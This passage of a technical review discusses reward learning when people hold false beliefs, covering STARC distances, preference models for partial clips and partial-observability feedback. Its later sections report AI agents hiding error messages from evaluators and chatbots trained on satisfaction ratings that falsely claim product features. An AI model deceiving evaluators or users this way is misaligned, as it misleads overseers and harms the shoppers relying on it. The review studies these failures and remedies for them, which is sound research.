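In Hong and colleagues' experiments, inferred rewards were much less sensitive to false beliefs than these constants would allow. They first simulated people in three small gridworlds, where a person could walk to a distant goal, whose reward of 3 the learner had to infer, or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Lava lay along the way to the goal, and 30% of moves went in a direction the person hadn't chosen. The more the simulated people underestimated this percentage, the more they preferred the dangerous walk to the goal. As their beliefs got worse, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally to the KL divergence. With five actions and γ = 0.98, the corollary's constant for these gridworlds is 75,000, so the theory guaranteed almost nothing about them.

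The second test used a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, and the unknown parameter was the landing pad's position. The simulated players were wrong about how much a unit of engine power would accelerate the craft. Again, small errors in the model were accompanied by small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 real players and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation policy into a model of a near-optimal player, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. It had to be accurate by the end, when the model was the same policy that had generated the data, but the error also fell along the way, with no sign of a small error in the model causing a large one in the reward.

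These results are encouraging for rewards that people's ordinary behaviour reveals clearly. Each experiment had one unknown number, which concerned where the person was trying to go. None of the experiments resembled the river with rare accidents. The gridworld learner was given the penalty for lava and did not have to infer it from how people behaved near lava.

### Different rewards, identical behaviour

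A second line of work assumes no prior knowledge of the reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when a learner with unlimited data is guaranteed to find a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Their Theorem 3.7 rules out this guarantee in any environment if the learner and the person use different dynamics. The theorem requires only that, under each set of dynamics, what they call *S′-redistribution* of the reward doesn't change behaviour.

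This means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. If τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′, then R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution when, for every state s and action a,

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')$$

Someone who cares about average reward behaves the same way under both, whether they always choose the best action, are Boltzmann-rational, or follow the soft Bellman equation.

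So far, the learner has known that getting across the river is worth 1. Suppose it doesn't know this. One villager gains 1 from getting across and loses 199 from falling in. Another loses 1 from getting across and gains 199 from falling in. Both believe that the ice holds 99.5% of the time, so both think crossing is worth 0 on average, and they behave identically. But the ice really holds 99% of the time, which makes crossing worth −1 on average to the first villager and +1 to the second. A robot can't work out which villager it is helping, however much data it has on their choices.

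More accurate beliefs don't remove the problem. If the villagers believe that the ice holds 99.05% of the time, the same thing happens with a gain of 19 and a loss of 1,981, or the reverse. As the belief gets closer to the truth, it takes larger rewards to cancel out under the belief and still leave a difference of 1 in reality.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate wrote that nearly correct dynamics would "presumably" lead to nearly correct optimal policies, and left the question for later work. A year later, they concluded that this is not guaranteed.

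### The STARC distance

To prove this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed a way to measure how different two reward functions are. The ordinary distance between their values is a poor measure of this, because doubling a reward function moves it a long way but leaves every preference between policies unchanged. Two opposite reward functions can also be very close together if all their values are near zero.

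They use a distance called STARC, which is always relative to particular dynamics and a particular discount factor. Its calculation has three steps:

1. For each reward function, consider all the versions that differ from it only by S′-redistribution or by *potential shaping*. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, which moves reward earlier or later without changing which policies are better. Take the version whose values have the smallest sum of squares.
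2. Divide it by its length, so that the overall scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

A STARC distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and a reward that gives every policy the same value is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. This regret is the most true reward that could be lost by switching from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the other reward function, as a share of the range of possible values.

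According to Theorem 5 of the 2024 paper, a learner that assumes dynamics τ₁ when the person uses different dynamics τ₂ can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 from the true reward, however close τ₁ and τ₂ are. This holds for any dynamics and discount factor used in the STARC distance. The theorem assumes that behaviour under each of τ₁ and τ₂ is unaffected by S′-redistribution, that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that any reward function of the state, action and next state is possible.

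The proof uses the same idea as the example of the two villagers. If τ₁ and τ₂ differ anywhere, some reward R† averages zero for every action under the person's dynamics but not under the learner's. A person with reward R† and a person with reward −R† are then both indifferent between all their options, so they behave identically. Under the learner's dynamics, the two rewards have a STARC distance of 1. Any reward the learner infers is therefore at least 0.5 away from one of them.

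Skalse and Abate also give a less extreme example, a grid where moving right takes the person straight to the right, but the person believes the ground is slippery and expects to land right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. We can add numbers to their example with one reward that gives 1 for each of those landings and another that gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward landings. Both rewards average 1 for moving right under the person's belief, so both lead the person to move right. On the real ground, moving right is better under the first reward, but moving left is better under the second.

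*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) repeats the theorem and concludes that inverse reinforcement learning should be used cautiously to infer what people want. However, a Boltzmann learner that assumes the wrong β still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because changing β only rescales the reward.

### Where the two answers part

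Both sets of theorems can be true because they concern different collections of possible rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward best explains the data, and describe uniqueness as a separate question from how sensitive the inference is. The two questions are connected for errors about dynamics, since Skalse and Abate's proof depends entirely on pairs of rewards that produce the same behaviour.

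Strong log-concavity already excludes such pairs. If two values of θ gave a person the same policy in some state, the curvature would make every action more probable halfway between them than at either value. That is impossible, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to one. Hong and colleagues' second condition therefore excludes by assumption the problem that Skalse and Abate study. Skalse and Abate call the condition "rather opaque" and point out that several rewards fit the data in most real cases.

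Which result applies depends on how much the designer knows about the reward. If only L is unknown, each value of L gives a different crossing rate, and the error in the inferred L shrinks in proportion to the error in the belief. If the reward for getting across is also unknown, the designer can't rule out the villagers who gain or lose 199. Skalse and Abate (2023) acknowledge that their negative results may not hold when the possible rewards are restricted to a smaller set that still includes the true one.

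Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action, a common restriction that Hong and colleagues use, doesn't help much. It prevents reward from being redistributed among next states, but a person's behaviour still stays the same if we add γ𝔼[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward, where the average uses the dynamics the person believes in. Under other dynamics, the same addition can change which policies are best. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem because their reward has a single unknown number, not because it leaves out the next state.

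The choice of distance can also make an error look larger or smaller. For the villagers with L = 2, the inferred loss of 0.5 is off by 1.5, a large error in the parameter. Yet on the river where the learner observed them, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is close to zero, because falling in is so rare there that the two rewards rank almost all policies alike. On the river where the ice holds 70% of the time, crossing is optimal under only one of them. A small STARC distance under one set of dynamics therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot using the inferred reward will act well under another.

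Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward parameters because the robot may have to act in an unfamiliar environment, and in some environments even a slight difference between rewards causes a large loss. Skalse and Abate similarly find that the standard models can't guarantee good behaviour under new dynamics, even if the learner's model of the person is exactly right.

Because STARC ignores the scale of a reward, it can also report a large error for people who care very little about the outcome. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, no limit on the change in behaviour, however strict, guarantees a STARC distance below 1. Two people with opposite but very weak preferences both act almost at random, so a tiny change in one person's behaviour makes it look like the other's. An engineer may reasonably worry less about this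 case than about the villager who would lose 199, since people who act almost at random probably don't mind much what the robot does.

In practice, false beliefs about dynamics are dangerous when they concern rare outcomes that matter a great deal. People tend to judge small probabilities poorly, and their routine choices give little evidence of how much they value such outcomes. If the designer also sets no limit on that value, nothing rules out a wrong estimate of it.

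### Learning from someone in a different environment

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study how well the learner performs rather than whether the inferred reward is right. The expert demonstrates in an environment with dynamics $T^E$, and the learner has to act in one with dynamics $T^L$, as when a self-driving car learns from someone driving a different model of car. The learner doesn't know $T^E$ and looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did.

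The comparison is with the policy $\pi_1$ that the same learner would find if the expert had demonstrated in the learner's own environment. If the learner finds $\pi_2$ instead, Theorem 1 limits the difference in true reward:

$$\big|V^{\pi_1} - V^{\pi_2}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, |R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L, T^E)$$

The distance $d$ between the dynamics is defined like $\Delta_P$. The theorem requires an expert who acts optimally in their own environment, a reward that depends only on the state, and a learner that can match the expert's visits exactly. With rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. Two policies can differ in value by at most 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99, so the bound is informative only when $d$ is below about 0.22 and 0.02, respectively.

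This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because the bound grows with the largest reward. If someone could lose 199, the bound allows a small difference in dynamics to cause a large loss.

Viano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an expert who can go to a good state or a bad one. Say the expert always heads for the good state but slips into the bad one 10% of the time. The learner's environment has no slips, so to visit the bad state as often as the expert did, the learner has to go there on purpose 10% of the time. The loss in this example is proportional to the difference in dynamics, and Viano and colleagues offer it as proof that their bound is tight. But the loss is smaller than the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The example therefore confirms only that the loss can grow in proportion to $d$.

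Their remedy trains the learner against an imaginary opponent. With probability 1 − α, the opponent takes control for one step and makes the worst available move. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the learner and the opponent together visit each state as often as the expert did, then keeps only the learner's part of the policy. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner always heads for the good one and the loss disappears.

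This works perfectly only because 1 − α matches the expert's slips. The general bound for the robust method is weaker than the one for the ordinary method because it has an extra term, $2(1-\alpha)|R|_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, on the right-hand side.

Viano and colleagues tested both methods in four gridworlds and in ObjectWorld, a grid where the reward depends on nearby coloured objects. They made up to 20% of the expert's moves and up to 10% of the learner's moves random. As the expert's environment became noisier, the ordinary method got steadily worse, while the robust one stayed closer to a policy planned with the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse because it allowed for accidents that didn't happen. A robust version for continuous movement also beat its ordinary counterpart. The main comparisons used the best-performing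 α, which makes the robust method look better than it would in practice, where people have to choose α without knowing the true reward. Making the opponent too strong does less harm than making it too weak, which brings back the original problem. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to half the estimated distance between the two sets of dynamics.

Skalse and Abate cite this method as an example of the more robust algorithms the field needs, but it addresses a difference between two environments rather than a false belief. Viano and colleagues' expert understands their own environment, and the states they visit reflect how it really works. A person with a false belief chooses according to the believed dynamics but ends up in states that reflect the true dynamics.

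Villagers who correctly believe that their ice holds 99.5% of the time cross exactly as often as villagers who wrongly believe this about ice that holds 99% of the time, so a learner that looks only at actions can't tell the two groups apart. If the learner interprets either group's choices using a figure of 99%, it infers L = 0.5.

A learner that matches visits to states can tell the two cases apart, because 0.5% of crossings end in the water in one and 1% in the other. But this doesn't help it with the false belief. The person and the learner share an environment, so $d$ is zero and the method has no mismatch to correct. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply either, because the person isn't acting optimally. On the original river, where the ice held only half the time, an ordinary learner of this kind would match the villagers' visits by crossing 73% of the time, as they do.

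## Do comparisons also remove errors about what the person believes?

A comparison removes errors about a person's beliefs only if it shows that person the outcomes. Suppose a learner shows the villagers two finished trajectories. In one, someone sets out across the ice and falls in, which the villagers value at −2. In the other, someone reaches the market by road, which they value at 0.5. The villagers pick the road however strong they think the ice is, because they can see that it broke this time. With β = 5, they pick the fall only about once in 270,000 comparisons.

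The learner that watched the villagers cross inferred that they would rather fall in than stay at home (L = −0.4). If that were true, they would pick the road here only 62% of the time. Ten answers in favour of the road multiply the odds favouring the true loss over the false one by about 115. These answers barely help to estimate the size of the loss, because a loss of 1 would produce almost the same answers. To measure it, the villagers would need to compare falling in with something about equally bad, such as losing goods worth 2.

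Now suppose that both clips stop after the first step, one onto the ice and the other along the road, so the villagers have to imagine the rest. They value the ice at 0.7 and the road at 0.5, so they pick the ice 73% of the time, as often as they cross it themselves. A learner that assumes they know the true risk again infers L = −0.4. It has the correct choice set, but it is still wrong about what the villagers expect to happen after the first clip ends.

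### Three models of how people score a clip

To learn from unfinished clips, the learner needs a model of how people score them. The three main models all put their scores into the Boltzmann formula. The table applies each to the first-step clips, using the villagers' own beliefs.

| Model | Score of a clip | Ice | Road | Chance of picking the ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ | 0 | 0 | 50% |
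| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_t \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big]$ | 0 | −0.2 | 73% |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 73% |

*Partial return* counts only the reward inside the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) say that nearly all recent work assumed that preferences depend on partial return, and they give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the reward in the second, while the coming crash isn't counted in the first. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

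*Cumulative advantage* measures how good the decisions in the clip were. Each action scores its value minus the value of the best available action, so a clip of optimal actions scores zero. Knox and colleagues introduced this model under the name *regret*, with the sign reversed. Regret here refers to the decisions in a clip, not to what a robot loses by acting on a wrong reward. They collected people's preferences in a gridworld and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to better policies.

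But the model requires people to recognise good decisions. *SP3O* (2026) criticises it for assuming that evaluators understand all of the environment's dynamics, and proposes a model between the regret and partial return models.

*Bootstrapped return* adds the reward in the clip to the reward that the person expects after its last state, $V(s_T)$. It agrees with cumulative advantage about the first-step clips but differs when the person has bad luck. Bootstrapped return gives the finished clip in which someone falls through the ice a score of −2. Cumulative advantage gives it 0, because the villagers still think that crossing was the right decision, and gives the road −0.2. Villagers who compared clips by cumulative advantage would pick the one with the fall 73% of the time, and the learner would be back at L = −0.4.

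So showing the outcome helps only if people judge the outcome and not the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) pursues the idea of getting people to follow the preference model the learner uses. For the villagers, "Which of these would you rather happen?" seems a safer question than "Who made the better choice?"

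### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that the learner should assume bootstrapped return and estimate $r$ and $V$ as separate functions. $V$ can be very inaccurate for the actual environment, since it is meant to capture the person's beliefs and keep them out of $r$.

On the river, the learner infers from finished clips that L = 2. It then infers from the first-step clips that the villagers value being on the ice at 0.7, which is 0.2 more than being on the road. It can solve q − 2(1 − q) = 0.7 to find that they think the ice holds nine times in ten. Methods that infer beliefs from actions usually need tasks with known rewards, but here the learner gets the rewards from the finished clips.

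The first-step clips alone would not be enough, because the villagers' choices would look the same if they enjoyed stepping onto ice and expected nothing from it. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that their approach relies on trajectories that show outcomes as well as actions.

Their *alignment theorem* rests on two axioms:

1. Some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete, endless futures, including uncertain ones.
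2. The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They imagine every future using the same policy π and dynamics P, under which the long-run frequency of each state doesn't depend on where the clip ended.

By the theorem, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all of the person's preferences between clips, and in every such pair, $r$ ranks complete futures correctly. The learner can therefore use any such pair it finds.

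To see why this works, let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. Measured against that average, a clip and its imagined continuation are worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\,\big] + V(s_T)$$

The person's beliefs affect only $\bar r$ and $V$. The learner discards $V$ when it plans, and subtracting the same $\bar r$ from every reward leaves the ranking of endless futures unchanged.

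The second axiom keeps the long-run average reward $\bar r$ the same everywhere, so it excludes people who think that a clip could change it. If villagers believe that a fall through the ice would leave them disabled for life, they expect a permanently lower average reward after it, and no finite $V$ can represent the difference. The theorem therefore doesn't cover some of the outcomes that people care about most.

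### Which learner works for which person?

Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens when the learner assumes one model and the person follows another. The table shows whether the learner recovers a reward that matches the person's preferences, given unlimited data. In the middle row, the learner knows the true dynamics.

| The person chooses by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
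|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return is the safest choice in every row, but it doesn't prevent errors when the person judges decisions using false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around approves of the robot moving left from the leftmost square, because they expect it to reappear on the right, near the treasure. The learner then infers that pushing against the left wall is rewarding in itself.

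The "no" in the bottom left corner matters most in practice, because learners usually assume partial return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this assumption can lead a learner to mistake value for reward. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states. If people choose by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return, the inferred reward equals $V$ plus a constant.

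This does harm even when the person's beliefs are correct. Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with three states. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where the reward is 0. At each step it can try to leave, and it succeeds with probability ε. It then reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 for each step it stays. From there it can move to a goal with reward M, which sends it back to the ordinary state.

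With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on earns about 1.1 per step. Relative to the ordinary state, the stepping stone has a value of 16.8 and the goal has a value of 18.9. An agent that treats these values as rewards will stay on the stepping stone, where it seems to earn 16.8 per step but actually loses 1, the worst possible result. With longer clips, the learner infers a mixture of reward and value, but Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

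They find something similar in an earlier experiment with Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on people's comparisons stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, apparently because the learned reward was high there.

Mistaking advantage for reward is less harmful in theory. According to Marklund and colleagues, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) found that the exact advantage function has the same optimal policies as the true reward, but that agents trained on an approximation of it performed poorly.

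### Clips that end in the same state

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One understood the grid, while the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on every corner. The simulated people compared short random clips, and the researchers removed every pair whose clips ended in the same state.

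The learner recovered the shared reward from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1, which is a lot for a problem with 50 unknown numbers (one reward and one value for each square). The simulated people followed the assumed model exactly, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but doesn't show whether real people meet them.

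Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the person's values by 2, 4 or 8. This is because the Boltzmann formula makes the amount a choice reveals about a small difference in reward proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of picking one of the clips. This product is 0.25 if the clips are otherwise equal, but about 0.0003 if their final states differ in value by 8 (with β = 1), because the person almost always picks the clip with the better ending.

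If both clips end in the same state, $V(s_T)$ cancels out of the comparison. The choice then depends only on the rewards in the clips, whatever the person believes about the future. In the grid experiment, fixing the final state made learning faster, and the speedup was largest when the values were large.

The learner could show the villagers one clip of a person who falls in, climbs out and walks home, and another of a person who stays at home throughout. Both clips end at home, so the learner can infer from their choice how bad they think the fall is. But the two endings must be the same in every way that matters to the villagers. If they expect the person who fell in to catch pneumonia, the endings differ, even if the learner records both as "at home". No such pair exists for an outcome with permanent effects, because the endings always differ.

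### Changing beliefs and people who don't look ahead

The theorem assumes that people imagine the future in the same way throughout the study, but watching clips may change what they expect. Suppose the learner begins with first-step clips and finds that the villagers value being on the ice at 0.7. After watching several people fall in, the villagers lower their estimate of the chance that the ice holds to the true 50%, which makes being on it worth −0.5. The learner then shows a clip of someone pausing on the bank before stepping onto the ice. The villagers don't mind the pause, but a learner that still uses 0.7 will infer that pausing has a reward of −1.2.

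Showing the clips in random order would keep the change in belief from consistently affecting one kind of clip more than another. A better solution is to compare stepping onto the ice after a pause with stepping onto it straight away. Both clips end on the ice, so the villagers' opinion of the ice at that moment cancels out, whatever it is. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to people who revise their beliefs as they watch, but they haven't done so.

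Beliefs seem to shift easily. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare videos of a self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen the crash preferred the more cautious driving more often (p = 0.015).

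The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video first. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and included only answers they gave with extreme confidence. The study therefore shows that one video can change people's choices, but it doesn't show how much beliefs drift in an ordinary study. The beliefs here were about what the car would do next, which is the policy π in the second axiom. They affect $V$ in the same way as beliefs about the ice.

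Dandekar and colleagues argue for correcting people's beliefs instead of filtering them out. If an agent can't drive precisely, people who assume it can will teach it to drive along the edge of a cliff. In a simulated gridworld with cliffs, an agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 when the simulated evaluator knew this and −8.5 when the evaluator assumed perfect control. But accurate beliefs didn't always help. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored 1.5 with an evaluator who knew this and 3.1 with one who assumed perfect control.

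People who never look ahead cause less trouble. They choose by partial return, which is bootstrapped return with $V = 0$ in every state, so the learner can discover that $V$ is zero. Strictly, they violate the second axiom, because someone who cared which state they were in and imagined the future consistently would not value all states equally. Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding a fictitious state with zero value and assuming the person believes that everything moves there when the clip ends. The theorem then applies, and $r$ is still correct.

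Errors are harder to deal with when people look further ahead in some comparisons than in others. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), some comparisons are easy because one answer is plainly bad, while others require careful thought about distant consequences. If people pay the same attention to every comparison, their limited attention only rescales the inferred reward. But if their attention varies, there may be no reward function that fits their choices. Bootstrapped return wouldn't solve this, because it also gives each clip a single score.

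### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Even a complete chatbot reply may resemble a clip that stops at the first step. Advice about what to buy, for example, has its main effect after the purchase. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evaluators who imagine how partial outputs will likely turn out and can reverse their preference if they expect a bad result.

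Evaluators may also miss things that have already happened, such as what a program did in the background. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only an observation $o$ and believes that trajectory $\xi$ lies behind it with probability $B(\xi \mid o)$. The evaluator scores the observation by its expected return,

$$\sum_{\xi} B(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi)$$

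where $G(\xi)$ is the true total reward of the trajectory. $B$ is a grounding function in the sense of Jeon and colleagues. The standard learner ignores it and treats the score as the reward of whatever really happened.

Suppose a robot carries goods across the river in fog. People on the bank see it set off but not arrive. They believe it gets across nine times in ten, so they score the crossing at 0.7. The standard learner gives 0.7 to every foggy crossing, including those where the goods sink, so it sends the robot across the ice.

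Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training leads to a worse policy than the best one, it fails in at least one of two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, people overestimate the policy more than they would overestimate the best one. In *overjustification*, the policy gives up true reward to stop people from underestimating it. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

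In their examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log. In one, the agent can suppress error messages, and an evaluator who isn't suspicious enough of a missing message will reward it for doing so. In another, a successful installation leaves no message, and an evaluator who is too suspicious will reward the agent for filling the log with details that nobody wants.

A learner that is given $B$ can do better. Lang and colleagues compared the two learners in four simulated cases. The standard learner never found the best policy, while the learner given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't determine the reward.

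In the fog example, if getting across is worth $a$ and falling in is worth $f$, the learner can infer from the score only that 0.9$a$ + 0.1$f$ = 0.7. Raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $f$ by 9 leaves the score unchanged. Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. A single clear day removes it here, because people who watch the goods fall in will score that at −2, so $a$ must be 1.

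When no ambiguity remains, they prove that a sufficiently small error in the assumed $B$ causes only a small error in the inferred return. The error in the return can still be many times larger than the error in $B$ if people think an accident is very unlikely, for the same reason as in the example of the river with strong ice.

Much recent work still assumes that the evaluator knows what happened. For example, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) allows the learner to be wrong about the state of the environment, but assumes that people's answers depend on what really happened.

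### Modelling what evaluators noticed

Nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible trajectory, so $B$ doesn't realistically describe what people think. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces $B$ with a short list of features. The evaluator believes each feature is present to some extent, and their score is the sum of these amounts, each weighted by how much they like the feature. If the learner is given the evaluator's beliefs about each example, it can solve for the weights.

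In one example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code. The relevant features are security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. One piece has a security hole, and the other three have none. Because the evaluator doesn't notice the hole, their opinion of security holes doesn't affect the scores, so the learner could conclude that security holes are desirable.

Adding a fifth piece of code, with a hole the evaluator notices, solves the problem. Suppose valid code with no visible fault scores 1 and valid code with a visible hole scores −4. The learner can then work out that a hole is worth −5 and apply that figure to the hole the evaluator missed. The evaluator doesn't have to notice every hole, as long as they notice some and the learner knows which.

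That second requirement is hard to meet, since a learner rarely knows what someone overlooked. Lang and Forré show that the learner doesn't need an exact model of the evaluator. A more general model is enough if it can represent everything the exact one can and the feedback leaves no ambiguity within it. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

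### Judging after the outcome

The learner can try to remove the evaluator's need to guess about the future, rather than model those guesses. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate what happens after a chatbot gives advice and show the evaluator the result before asking for a judgement. They call this *hindsight simulation*.

They trained small language models to advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. A larger language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations, which produced 10,000 training comparisons per task. The true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid.

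When the evaluator judged conversations before seeing the outcome, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the evaluator judged after seeing the outcome, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with the trained chatbots. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

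| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate judgements fail as a training signal, since people liked both chatbots equally until they saw what they had bought. The differences in the other three rows were highly significant. However, the judgements used for training came from a language model, so the study doesn't test hindsight feedback from people. The outcomes were also simple, because a product either met the requirement or didn't. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

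They point out that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. A chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating a television's resolution if its words can't influence the simulated television. But an inaccurate simulator can still make the scores wrong. If the simulated ice holds nine times in ten, the villagers will see nine successful crossings for every fall and give the advice "cross the ice" an average score of 0.7, which reflects the simulator's error instead of their own false belief.

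The learner can avoid this by attaching each score to the simulated outcome instead of the advice. The villagers score a fall at −2 no matter how often the simulator produces one, so the learner can combine that score with its own measurement of the ice. The learner needs accurate probabilities to plan, but not to infer the reward.

How developers train a simulator also matters. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines initially accurate language models that list the possible outcomes of an action and give each a probability. Further training used the standard two-option Boltzmann formula and a truthful judge's comparisons of which outcome was more realistic. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur, and the models then overestimated a hazard and held back safe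 actions. Training on the outcomes themselves kept the misplaced probability to at most 1.4 points.
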